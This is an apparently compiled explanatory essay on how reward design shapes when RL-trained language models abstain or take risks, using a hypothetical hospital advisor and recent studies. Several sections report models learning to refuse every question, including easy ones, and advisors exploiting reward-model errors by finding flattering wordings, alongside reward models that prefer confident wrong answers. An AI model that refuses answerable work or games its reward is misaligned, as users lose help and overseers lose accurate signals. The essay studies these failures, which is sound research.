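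He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts, using random targets up to 90%, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed, nor did those trained with TruthRL, a method by Wei et al. that uses GRPO with a fixed penalty of 1.

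An accuracy of 81% is still well below a target of 90%, and the shortfall depended heavily on the subject. To measure it, He and colleagues averaged the number of points by which accuracy fell short across ten targets from 0% to 90%. The largest possible average is 45 points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy when answering everything | Average shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 92% | 0 |
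| HotpotQA, questions about supplied texts | 68% | 1 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 36% | 16 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | 14% | 26 |
| SimpleQA Verified, factual knowledge | 5% | 38 |

Ordinary training without a target gave a shortfall of 39 points on SimpleQA Verified, so RLEC barely helped. He and colleagues also scored the models with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. RLEC averaged −0.107 per question, which is worse than the 0 a model would score by never answering. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did no better on this benchmark, at −0.132. The training questions did not require recalling obscure facts, so the model may not have learned to recognise when its memory was unreliable. The payment sets a cutoff on the model's own estimate of p, so a model whose estimate is far too high answers too many questions even when it applies the cutoff correctly.

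It is also unclear which version of the method is best. He and colleagues preferred the version with a rising k because it answered more questions correctly when it could not abstain, but the versions with k fixed at 0 or 0.5 had smaller average shortfalls. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain every failure either. Mohamadi and colleagues used an algorithm without that step and trained one mathematics model with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. If a model ignores the stated penalty, random penalties have the same effect as their average, which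 here implies a cutoff of 78% at every stated penalty. The model may have needed more training to learn to distinguish the penalties, since these runs lasted 150 steps and those of He and colleagues nearly 600.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but makes the rewards depend on the group of responses to each question. The reward for abstaining is about 0.31 if the other responses include one correct answer and three wrong ones, and about −0.31 if they include three correct answers and one wrong one. Wrong answers are also penalized more when the model gave them with high confidence. This gives training more information about each question, but the threshold stays at 50%, so a user cannot choose a target.

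### How a model can stop answering altogether

Training can also end with a model that refuses every question, including those it would almost certainly get right. Che and colleagues explain this by looking at the individual updates. Let π be the model's probability of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ the log-odds in the starting model, and V the expected reward for answering. With a KL penalty of strength β, an update changes v in proportion to

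π(1 − π)[V − β(v − v₀)]

Setting the bracket to zero gives the best policy calculated earlier. The factor π(1 − π) determines how fast training approaches it. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so a model that has almost stopped answering learns about 250 times more slowly. The factor also multiplies the KL term, so the pull towards the starting model weakens by the same proportion as the effect of the reward.

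Slow learning alone doesn't cause a collapse. If the model could adjust each question separately, it would keep answering the questions with a positive V. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold together:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the average p is below the cutoff.
- All questions depend on the same part of the model to decide whether to answer, and this part has a limited range, so pressure to abstain on hard questions spreads to easy ones.
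- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which gives a cutoff of 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering everything earns −2.36 per question on average, answering nothing earns 0, and answering only the easier fifth earns 0.145. A model that switches from answering everything to answering nothing therefore gets 94% of the possible improvement. The developer would see the average reward rise steadily towards zero and could easily think training was working when the model was learning not to answer.

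A KL penalty of ordinary strength doesn't stop a model from learning to abstain on everything. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, always abstaining gives a divergence of only 2.1, so the penalty is about 0.1 when β is 0.05. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the answering rate above zero, but only at about 2% in this example.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using factual questions. In the training set, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right between 15% and 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. On 500 other questions that the model could reliably answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.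 In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median stayed at 100%. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model once. Within ten steps, its answer rate fell to about one in 10,000, and it stayed there for some 6,000 steps. By step 8,000, its average probability of answering the well-known questions had risen to 65%. With the same payment and the same starting model, the rate was close to zero or 65%, depending on when training stopped.

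These experiments show that a collapse can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering all of them would lose reward. Their models also had to use their first token, a word or part of a word, to decide whether to answer, before doing any reasoning.

Experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles suggest that something similar can happen in models that reason before answering. Without a penalty for wrong answers, their model solved 84% of the puzzles, so at that accuracy answering every puzzle loses reward once the penalty exceeds about 5. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the paper's main text reports that the model abstained on every puzzle, but an appendix caption implies that it still answered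 some. If it did abstain on every puzzle, training missed a better policy, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned an average of 0.56 per puzzle with a penalty of 20.

Losing reward on average was not enough to make the medical models collapse. Their accuracy without a penalty was only 50%, so with a penalty of 2, answering everything would have lost an average of 0.5 per question, and with a penalty of 5, it would have lost 2. The models trained with those penalties still answered 21% and 7% of the questions, respectively.

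### How rare answers move the cutoff to one half

GRPO causes a different error when a model has almost stopped answering. In a group of eight responses with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training therefore makes answering more likely when p is above one half, as if the penalty were 1.

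With a penalty of 4.5, this affects every question with p between 50% and 82%. The ideal model would abstain on all of them. Under GRPO, training lowers the probability of answering while answers are common but raises it once they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the probability settles at a level roughly inversely proportional to the group size. Doubling the group size would therefore roughly halve the rate of answering these questions, while raising the penalty might hardly change it.

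Some developers discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't prevent the shift in the cutoff, because the expected effect of the reward per sampled response stays the same. TruthRL avoids the shift because its penalty is already 1.

The evidence for this effect is narrower than the evidence for the collapse. Che and colleagues confirmed it by calculating every possible group outcome and by training a four-parameter decision component on top of an unchanged language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect the direction or speed of learning. Their experiments with complete models used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

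### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence r. Its reward is α for a correct answer plus 1 − (Y − r)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is a form of the Brier score, and its expected value is highest when r equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The system abstains only after training, when r falls below the desired cutoff. Because the model answers every question during training, training keeps correcting its confidence.

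The payment for correct answers is needed because the Brier score alone favours predictable failures, as it did for the expert who recommends treatments. With that score alone, an honest model would average 0.79 when p is 30% and 0.91 when p is 10%. Any α above 1 removes the incentive to fail predictably. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the averages become 1.39 and 1.11.

In the runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of well-known questions that the system answered rose from 47% to about 80%. In the single run with 7 billion parameters, it reached 98%. Che and colleagues used a separate trained component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they have not shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words. The method also no longer controls the rate through the payment, because the cutoff is now a setting outside the model.

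### What a designer can infer from the payment

A designer can calculate the best policy's cutoff from the payment alone. To judge whether training will get close to that cutoff, the designer also needs to know the starting model's accuracy and the training algorithm. If the accuracy is below the cutoff, a collapse is possible. If the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, a penalty of 10 may have much the same effect as a penalty of 1.

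A trained model can have a hit rate above the cutoff without having learned the right rule, for example by answering only one easy question in a thousand. It is more informative to check how often the model, or a version trained without a penalty, would have been right on the questions it declined. Mohamadi and colleagues did this for the mathematics model with a penalty of 1. On the 154 problems it declined at least half the time, the model without a penalty was right 34% of the time, below the cutoff of 50%. On the 500 well-known questions that Che and colleagues used to measure the collapse, the corresponding figure was at least 94%, far above the cutoff of 82%.

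To reach a particular risk rate, the designer still has to measure the rate on the questions users will ask, change the payment and train again. A hospital would need the same trial and error with its human advisor, but here each trial is a training run. For the small medical models, the training steps of each run took roughly three to four hours on eight graphics processors, so trying five penalties was practical. With a much larger model, a developer may be able to try only one or two.

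## What changes when the reward is a learned estimate?

The mathematics and medical questions in those experiments came with answer keys, but a hospital has none, so the advisor's developer may have to base the reward on a reward model's estimate of success.

Let m now be this estimate, rather than the probability that a committee approves the advice. Suppose the developer gives 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for safe advice. With true outcomes, recommending the new treatment earns 2p − 1 on average, so the cutoff is 0.5. With estimates it earns 2m − 1, so the advisor recommends the treatment when m is above 0.5. The advisor's own estimate of the patient's chances no longer affects its reward. If it estimates them at 30% but has learned that the reward model will estimate them at 60%, it still earns more by recommending the treatment than by giving safe advice.

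If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and m always equals p, the advisor recommends the treatment to 50% of patients, and 75% of those do well. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below change only the error in m.

### An estimate that is always too high

Suppose m is always 0.1 above p. The advisor then recommends the treatment whenever p is above 0.4, so the risk rate is 60% instead of the intended 50%, and the hit rate falls to 70%. In the least promising case where the advisor still recommends it, the treatment succeeds only 40% of the time.

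The mapping between bonus and rate shifts but remains one-to-one. If a failure costs 1, a success reward of s puts the cutoff at 1/(1 + s) on m, which is 0.1 lower on p. Reducing s from 1 to 2/3 raises the cutoff on m to 0.6 and brings the rate back to 50%. The developer can find this value without knowing the bias or observing any outcomes, because measuring the rate only requires counting recommendations. The advisor then treats exactly the right patients, since the reward model still ranks them correctly. The only rates the developer can't set are very low ones, because estimates can't exceed 1, so all patients with p above 0.9 get the same score and no cutoff can separate them.

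A bias that differs between patients is harder to correct. Suppose m is 0.2 too high for half of the patients and 0.2 too low for the other half. The advisor recommends the treatment to 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, so the overall rate is still 50%. But the hit rate is 71% instead of 75%, because some overrated patients replace underrated ones. Changing the bonus would move both cutoffs together and leave the gap between them.

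### Reward models that prefer confident answers

The wording of an answer can cause this kind of uneven bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test set and added a line stating a random confidence to each answer. They then compared copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and one with 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently favored the more confident copy, even when the answer was the worse of its pair.

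Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same preference in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They compared direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

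A reward model that gives lower scores to hedged answers may well give lower scores to safe advice too, although hedging isn't the same as abstaining. Suppose it takes 0.4 off the reward for safe advice. By the general formula, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to (−0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.3, and the risk rate rises to 70%, even though the developer never chose to reward risk.

Both groups of researchers found ways to reduce the bias. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model so that high confidence raised the score of a good answer and lowered the score of a bad one. In one test on school mathematics, training an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward lowered its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary training.

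Their other method leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores the answer without its stated confidence, compares the score with a running average, and adds 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5) to the score. An answer that scores 1 above the average and states 90% confidence gains 0.8, while one that scores 1 below the average with the same confidence loses 0.8. This penalizes confident bad answers, but because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, a model that fully maximized it would state either 100% or 0%. A model trained on the Brier score, by contrast, does best by stating p. The method also relies on the reward model to score good answers higher than bad ones.

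Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward models' internal activations, removing the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. Afterwards, each model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers on questions where it hadn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

A related correction for stated confidence needed tuning. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At one and a half times that strength, almost no correlation remained in any of the five models.

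The method didn't work on every bias. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, although they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues couldn't remove this tendency without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A doctor who mentions that the new treatment looks suitable might therefore raise the score for recommending it. These tests covered only the reward models, not advisors trained on them.

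### Noise can leave the rate unchanged

Suppose the reward model gives 70% of patients exactly the right score and the rest a random score between 0 and 1, perhaps because their records are incomplete. Out of 1,000 patients, the advisor recommends the treatment to 350 of the 700 with accurate scores and about 150 of the 300 with random ones. The recommendation rate is 50%, as intended, but only half of the 150 with random scores do well, so the hit rate falls from 75% to 67.5%.

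The rate is also right at every other cutoff, because the random scores are spread as evenly as the true probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.8, the advisor recommends the treatment to 20% of patients, as it should, but 78% of them do well instead of 90%. Even if every score were random, the bonus would still set the rate perfectly. Reaching the target rate therefore doesn't show that the reward model is sound, and a developer also has to check how the recommended patients fared.

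A better reward model can even move the rate away from its target. If the model can't distinguish its random scores from the others, its best estimate is 0.15 + 0.7 times the score. With a cutoff of 0.5, the advisor would recommend the treatment to the same patients as before. With a cutoff of 0.8, it would recommend the treatment only to patients whose original score was at least about 0.93, so the rate would fall from 20% to 7%. These recommendations would meet the intended standard of an 80% chance of success, which many of the old ones did not. A developer who wanted a rate of 20% would have to raise the bonus after improving the reward model.

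### Searching for a better score

A language model can phrase the same recommendation in many ways. Suppose a treatment succeeds half the time for a group of patients, but the reward model gives each wording an independent random score between 0 and 1. An advisor that tries one wording and recommends the treatment when the score is above 0.5 will recommend it to 50% of the group. If it tries n wordings and keeps the one with the highest score, the rate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

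| Wordings tried | Risk rate with a success reward of 1 | Success reward needed for a 50% rate | KL divergence of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 0.09 | 1.20 |

When the advisor tries four wordings, the winning scores above the cutoff average 0.83, but the treatment still works only half the time. The advisor has found wordings that the reward model overrates, which does not help the patients. How often it recommends the risky treatment now depends on how many wordings it tries as well as on the bonus. The developer could bring that rate back to 50% by cutting the success reward to 0.19, but would have to cut it again if the advisor tried more wordings.

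Training can find high-scoring wordings without explicitly comparing several, since it makes them more probable. The KL penalty limits how much more probable they become. Suppose the starting model recommends the treatment to half of this group and can choose among a very large number of wordings. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives odds of β sinh(1/β) for recommending the treatment, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The recommendation rate is 54% when β is 1, 64% when β is 0.5, 87% when β is 0.25, and more than 99% when β is 0.1. If the reward model gave every wording its correct score of 0.5, the rate would be 50% for any β.

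If only the 30% of patients with incomplete records get such scores, the effect is smaller. With four wordings, the overall rate rises from 50% to 63% and the hit rate falls to 64%. The overall rate can't exceed 65% however many wordings the advisor tries, because accurate scores still limit the rate for the other patients.

### How far can a developer optimise a learned reward?

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stops improving or declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller models on its preferences and optimised answers against them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from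 the starting model, then fell.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its preferences had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used the trained reward model to select the best of N, for values of N up to 8,192. They recorded the highest gold score across all values of N.

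This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferences contained no noise, while a straight line in the number of comparisons explained only about half. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because for the smallest reward model the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and slightly better with enough added noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

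Their theory explains why both optimisation and data have limits. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and a is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

A divergence of 2 therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, however much data the developer has. Beyond a certain divergence, the amount of data limits the gain, and adding more raises that limit only slowly. Doubling the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify increasing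 the divergence by about 2.3.

In this theory, the gain can level off but need not decline, because the proof uses the best possible estimate of quality given the data. A reward model that gave this estimate would score every wording in the earlier example at 0.5, because the differences between wordings are meaningless, so the advisor would gain nothing by searching. The harm comes from a reward model that gives different scores based on these meaningless differences.

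These experiments measured the general quality of answers and didn't count risky recommendations, but they still give a developer a reason to limit optimisation, even if that makes the cutoff less sharp. Economists have a similar argument for weak incentives, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same economic theory. A garage can count repairs more easily than it can check a diagnosis, so paying mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. Paying less per repair may work better. For the hospital's advisor, scaling down every reward acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the advisor gains less from finding flattering wordings.

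### What is a bonus of 1 worth?

So far, m has been an estimate of a probability, so a value of 0.5 has a clear meaning. Many reward models instead learn from a rater's judgments of which of two answers is better, and their scores have no natural unit.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, it says that a rater prefers the first with probability

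1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/T))

where T measures how noisy the raters' choices are. The log-odds of preferring the first answer are therefore (r₁ − r₂)/T. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the difference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Multiplying the rewards and T by the same number changes nothing either. Comparisons alone can't separate a large difference in quality judged by noisy raters from a small one judged by careful raters. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows, the standard form of the model fixes the scale only by assuming that T is 1.

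Suppose careful raters prefer safe advice for a certain patient 90% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of safe advice. If the raters hold the same views but are in a hurry, so that T doubles, they choose safe advice only 75% of the time, and the learned gap falls to 1.1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also gives the 75% figure. Now the developer adds a success bonus of 2, multiplied by the patient's estimated success probability of 0.8. The resulting 1.6 is enough to make the advisor recommend the new treatment if the raters were hurried, but not if they were careful.

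If the reward model scores both recommendations, the separate shift for each prompt cancels when they are compared. The shift can change the advice if the developer fixes the reward for safe advice at 0 and uses the reward model only for the risky recommendation. Recommending the treatment could then score −1 for one patient and 1 for another with the same prospects, and the advisor would recommend it only to the second.

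*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward, given unlimited data. If raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern and T is known, comparisons reveal the size of the differences between rewards, because the frequency of errors shows how close two options are. If raters never make errors, comparisons reveal only the order.

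Knowing how raters rank the outcomes isn't enough to set a cutoff. Suppose error-free raters rank a success above safe advice, and safe advice above a failure. With safe advice at 0, rewards of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure fit this ranking and give a cutoff of 50%. Rewards of 1 and −9 also fit it but give 90%, and rewards of 9 and −1 fit it but give 10%.

Raters can supply the missing information by choosing between gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent preferences over gambles determine a reward except for its zero point and scale. For a single recommendation, neither affects the cutoff c = (u + f)/(s + f). A developer could ask raters whether they would take a treatment with a 60% chance of success or stay with the safe option, then repeat the question with other probabilities. If they switch to the treatment at 70%, the cutoff they want is 70%, provided they treat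 probabilities consistently. The scale would still be unknown, so with a KL penalty the developer couldn't calculate how sharply the advisor would follow this cutoff.

Disagreement among raters causes another difficulty. If 75% of choices favour safe advice, every rater might see a moderate advantage, or half might be certain and the other half indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that comparisons of two answers can't in general identify such a mix of raters, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more. The developer therefore couldn't tell whether a bonus that outweighs the learned gap was overriding a mild preference shared by all the raters or the firm judgement of half of them.

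### Where the bonus enters

A bonus has a clear meaning if the developer applies it to a predicted success probability. The reward model estimates only the probability that the treatment will work, and a separate formula turns that estimate into a reward. The developer can check whether about 70% of patients with an estimate of 0.7 do well, at least among those who received the treatment. To change the bonus, the developer changes a number in the formula and retrains the advisor with the same reward model.

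A developer might instead tell raters to give extra credit for risky advice that succeeds, and train a reward model on their choices. The size of the bonus depends on how the raters interpret the instruction. The developer could estimate it by showing them the same recommendation with and without news that it succeeded. If they preferred the version with the success 88% of the time, the bonus would be about 2 in the reward model's units. Increasing the bonus would require new instructions, new ratings and a new reward model, and the new ratings might be more or less noisy.

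Raters who judge advice before the outcome is known can reward it only for sounding likely to succeed, so confident wording directly affects the supposed success bonus.

Combining the two approaches brings back the problem of units. In the example with careful and hurried raters, the predicted success probability was the same, but the developer added it to a preference score on an arbitrary scale. Any change in the raters or the reward model can change how much the bonus counts relative to the preference score, even if the bonus stays numerically the same.

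### Ensembles and fresh data

Developers often try to reduce errors by averaging several reward models, known as an ensemble. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of success for each patient in a group, and each reward model's estimate is off by a random amount of up to 0.3 in either direction. With one reward model and four wordings to try, the advisor finds a wording that scores above 0.5 for 52% of these patients, though it shouldn't recommend the treatment to any of them. With the average of four reward models whose errors are independent, the figure falls to 3%.

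Now suppose that all four reward models also overrate these patients by 0.25. The average estimate is then centred on 0.55, and the advisor recommends the treatment to 99% of the group, compared with 97% under a single reward model. Averaging reduces the random errors but leaves the shared one, which then affects the recommendations more consistently. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the best policy for the average reward, including any bias that the members share.

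Reward models often share errors because developers fine-tune them from the same base model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Even then, the members shared some faults. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, so averaging their scores would not remove that preference.

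Some ensembles use the lowest estimate instead of the average. This makes over-optimisation harder, but it also changes how often the advisor recommends the treatment. If two reward models give each wording independent random scores, both are above 0.5 only a quarter of the time. An advisor that tries one wording would recommend the treatment to 25% of patients, and one that tries four would recommend it to 68%. Adding a third reward model would lower both figures, so the developer would have to set the bonus again.

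Another remedy is to collect new data after the advisor has changed and retrain the reward model. If the advisor has found a wording that scores higher than it should, the new data will contain many examples of it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy on it.

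Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth. For most versions of the process, the gains shrank after three rounds. Keeping the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest, presumably because training on only the newest data can bring back faults that earlier data had exposed. Starting each round from the original policy was also safer than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

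Wolf and colleagues could get new preferences from the large model immediately, but the hospital would have to wait for new outcomes and would see them only for patients who received the treatment. Each round would also change the reward model's errors, so the bonus that produced the target rate in one round might not in the next.

### Designing the reward as a contract

A developer can adjust a reward model's scores before passing them to the advisor. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of reward as a contract problem and models it as a Stackelberg game. The developer first commits to a reward, and the language model then chooses its best policy under a KL penalty.

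In their example, a starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses these values as rewards and β is 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3, which exaggerate the user's preference, raise this to 69% by offsetting the starting model's tendency to give the slanted answer.

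Unlimited exaggeration would encourage over-optimisation, so Wang and colleagues require every reward to lie between 0 and a maximum B. They prove that the best reward then gives B to answers whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to answers below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average value the user gets from the resulting policy.

This reward would improve the advice in the earlier example of three patient groups with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With β at 1 and rewards of 2 for a success and −1 for a failure, the risk rate was 61% and the hit rate 57%. If the hospital values outcomes at the same amounts and B is 3, the best reward gives 3 for recommending the treatment to the 0.5 and 0.8 groups and 3 for safe advice to the 0.2 group. The risk rate rises to 65% and the hit rate to 64%.

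This reward gives the hospital the best advice, but the bonus no longer sets the rate smoothly. If the hospital raises the value of a success from 2 to 3, the treatment is still the better choice for the same two groups, so the advisor's rewards and its rate stay the same. The rate moves in steps again, as it did without a KL penalty, and each step is about 30 percentage points.

An all-or-nothing reward also makes small errors in the estimate matter more. If the reward model puts a patient's chance of success slightly above the threshold where the treatment becomes worthwhile, the advisor gets the full reward for recommending it, even if the true chance is slightly below. Wang and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which the reward rises along an S-shaped curve around the threshold. This also makes the recommendation rate respond gradually to the bonus again.

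They tested the soft version by using the reward to steer answers as a model wrote them, without changing the model's parameters. The soft version had the highest average reward in every setting they reported. In one, the average was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the original reward and 3.33 with the shaped one. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those produced with the original reward in about 67% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

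### When the advisor has the wrong beliefs

With a learned reward, the error is in the payment, whereas a human advisor may be paid for true outcomes but misjudge how likely they are. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows how actions affect outcomes and an agent whose beliefs about this differ. In small simulated environments with three successive decisions, the principal promised this agent higher payments than it promised an agent with correct beliefs. But the agent overestimated how often it would earn them, so the principal paid less and was better off.

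For a single recommendation, an advisor's error in estimating p needs the same correction as a steady bias in the reward model. If the advisor overestimates p by 0.1 and the penalty for failure is 1, a success reward of 2/3 makes it recommend risk 50% of the time. If it underestimates p by 0.1, the reward has to be 1.5 for the same rate. Further training affects the two errors differently. An advisor rewarded for true outcomes loses reward through its own mistakes, so it has a reason to correct them, whereas one rewarded by a reward model gains from that model's mistakes and can get better at finding them.

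Yılmaz and colleagues also had the principal infer the agent's beliefs from its actions over 200 rounds, choosing from about 300 possible sets of beliefs. The principal consistently identified the right set when each round had three decisions, but sometimes failed when each had only one, because some situations hardly ever arose. Even small errors about the agent's beliefs could noticeably change the payments and cost the principal a lot. An advisor who makes one recommendation per patient is closer to the one-decision case.

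A principal can also skip the inference and try different contracts. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal tried 21 ways of sharing the payoff with an agent that worked on mathematics problems. After 3,000 rounds, it chose a share close to the theoretical best. But the agent was already trained and didn't change during the trials. With a learned reward, each change of bonus requires another training run, in which the agent may find errors in the reward model that it missed in the last run.

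## What if the advisor's signals and many outcomes are never observed?

A reward model has to learn from records of past cases. The hospital's records list the patients for whom the advisor recommended the new treatment and how those patients did. They don't include the advisor's success probabilities or how the new treatment would have worked for patients who received the standard one.

### One record, many cutoffs

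Suppose one advisor's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its cutoff is 0.5. It recommends the treatment to half of its patients, and 75% of those do well. Another advisor relies on a genetic test that puts the success probability at 0.25 for half of its patients and 0.75 for the other half. This advisor would have the same record with any cutoff between 0.25 and 0.75.

The difference matters once the hospital changes the payment. If a failure costs the advisor 1 and safe advice earns 0, raising the success reward from 1 to 2 lowers the cutoff to 1/3. The advisor with evenly spread probabilities then recommends the treatment to 67% of patients. The advisor with the genetic test stays at 50%, as it does for every reward between 1/3 and 3. Just above 3, it recommends the treatment to everyone, and the hospital could not have predicted this jump from its records.

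Researchers who study discrimination call this the problem of inframarginality. A common test for bias, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, compares success rates. If police search one group of drivers on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often. But the success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it can differ between groups even when police apply the same cutoff to both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10% find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers.

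The problem remains even when the probabilities are spread smoothly. Simoiu and colleagues also construct two smooth distributions that both give a search rate of 64% and a hit rate of 44%, though the cutoff is 35% in one and 25% in the other.

We can sometimes tell which of two cutoffs is higher from the rate and the hit rate together. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that a group with a lower rate and a higher hit rate must face the higher cutoff if one group's share of the cases steadily rises or falls as p increases. This condition roughly held in their data on loans, law students, bail and police searches. It can fail when the evidence separates good cases from bad ones better in one group than in the other. In their counterexample, a bank applies the same 50% cutoff to two groups, but one has a lending rate of 50% and a repayment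 rate of 62%, and the other has 38% and 67%.

Advisors who differ in skill create the same difficulty. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* estimates that skill explains 39% of the variation in how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Less skilled radiologists chose lower cutoffs for diagnosing it because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. A hospital that saw only their high rate of diagnosis might try to change their incentives even though they needed training.

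A developer can learn more by changing the success reward. Suppose a higher reward raises the risk rate from 50% to 60% and lowers the hit rate from 75% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients, the advisor now makes 100 more risky recommendations and gets 45 more successes, so the added patients had an average p of 45%. We used the same calculation earlier to find the success rates of the questions that Mohamadi and colleagues' models dropped as the penalty rose. Economists call this a marginal outcome test when it compares cases where the decision maker is indifferent. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes finding those cases as the main obstacle to using the test, but a developer can find them by training a second model with a different reward.

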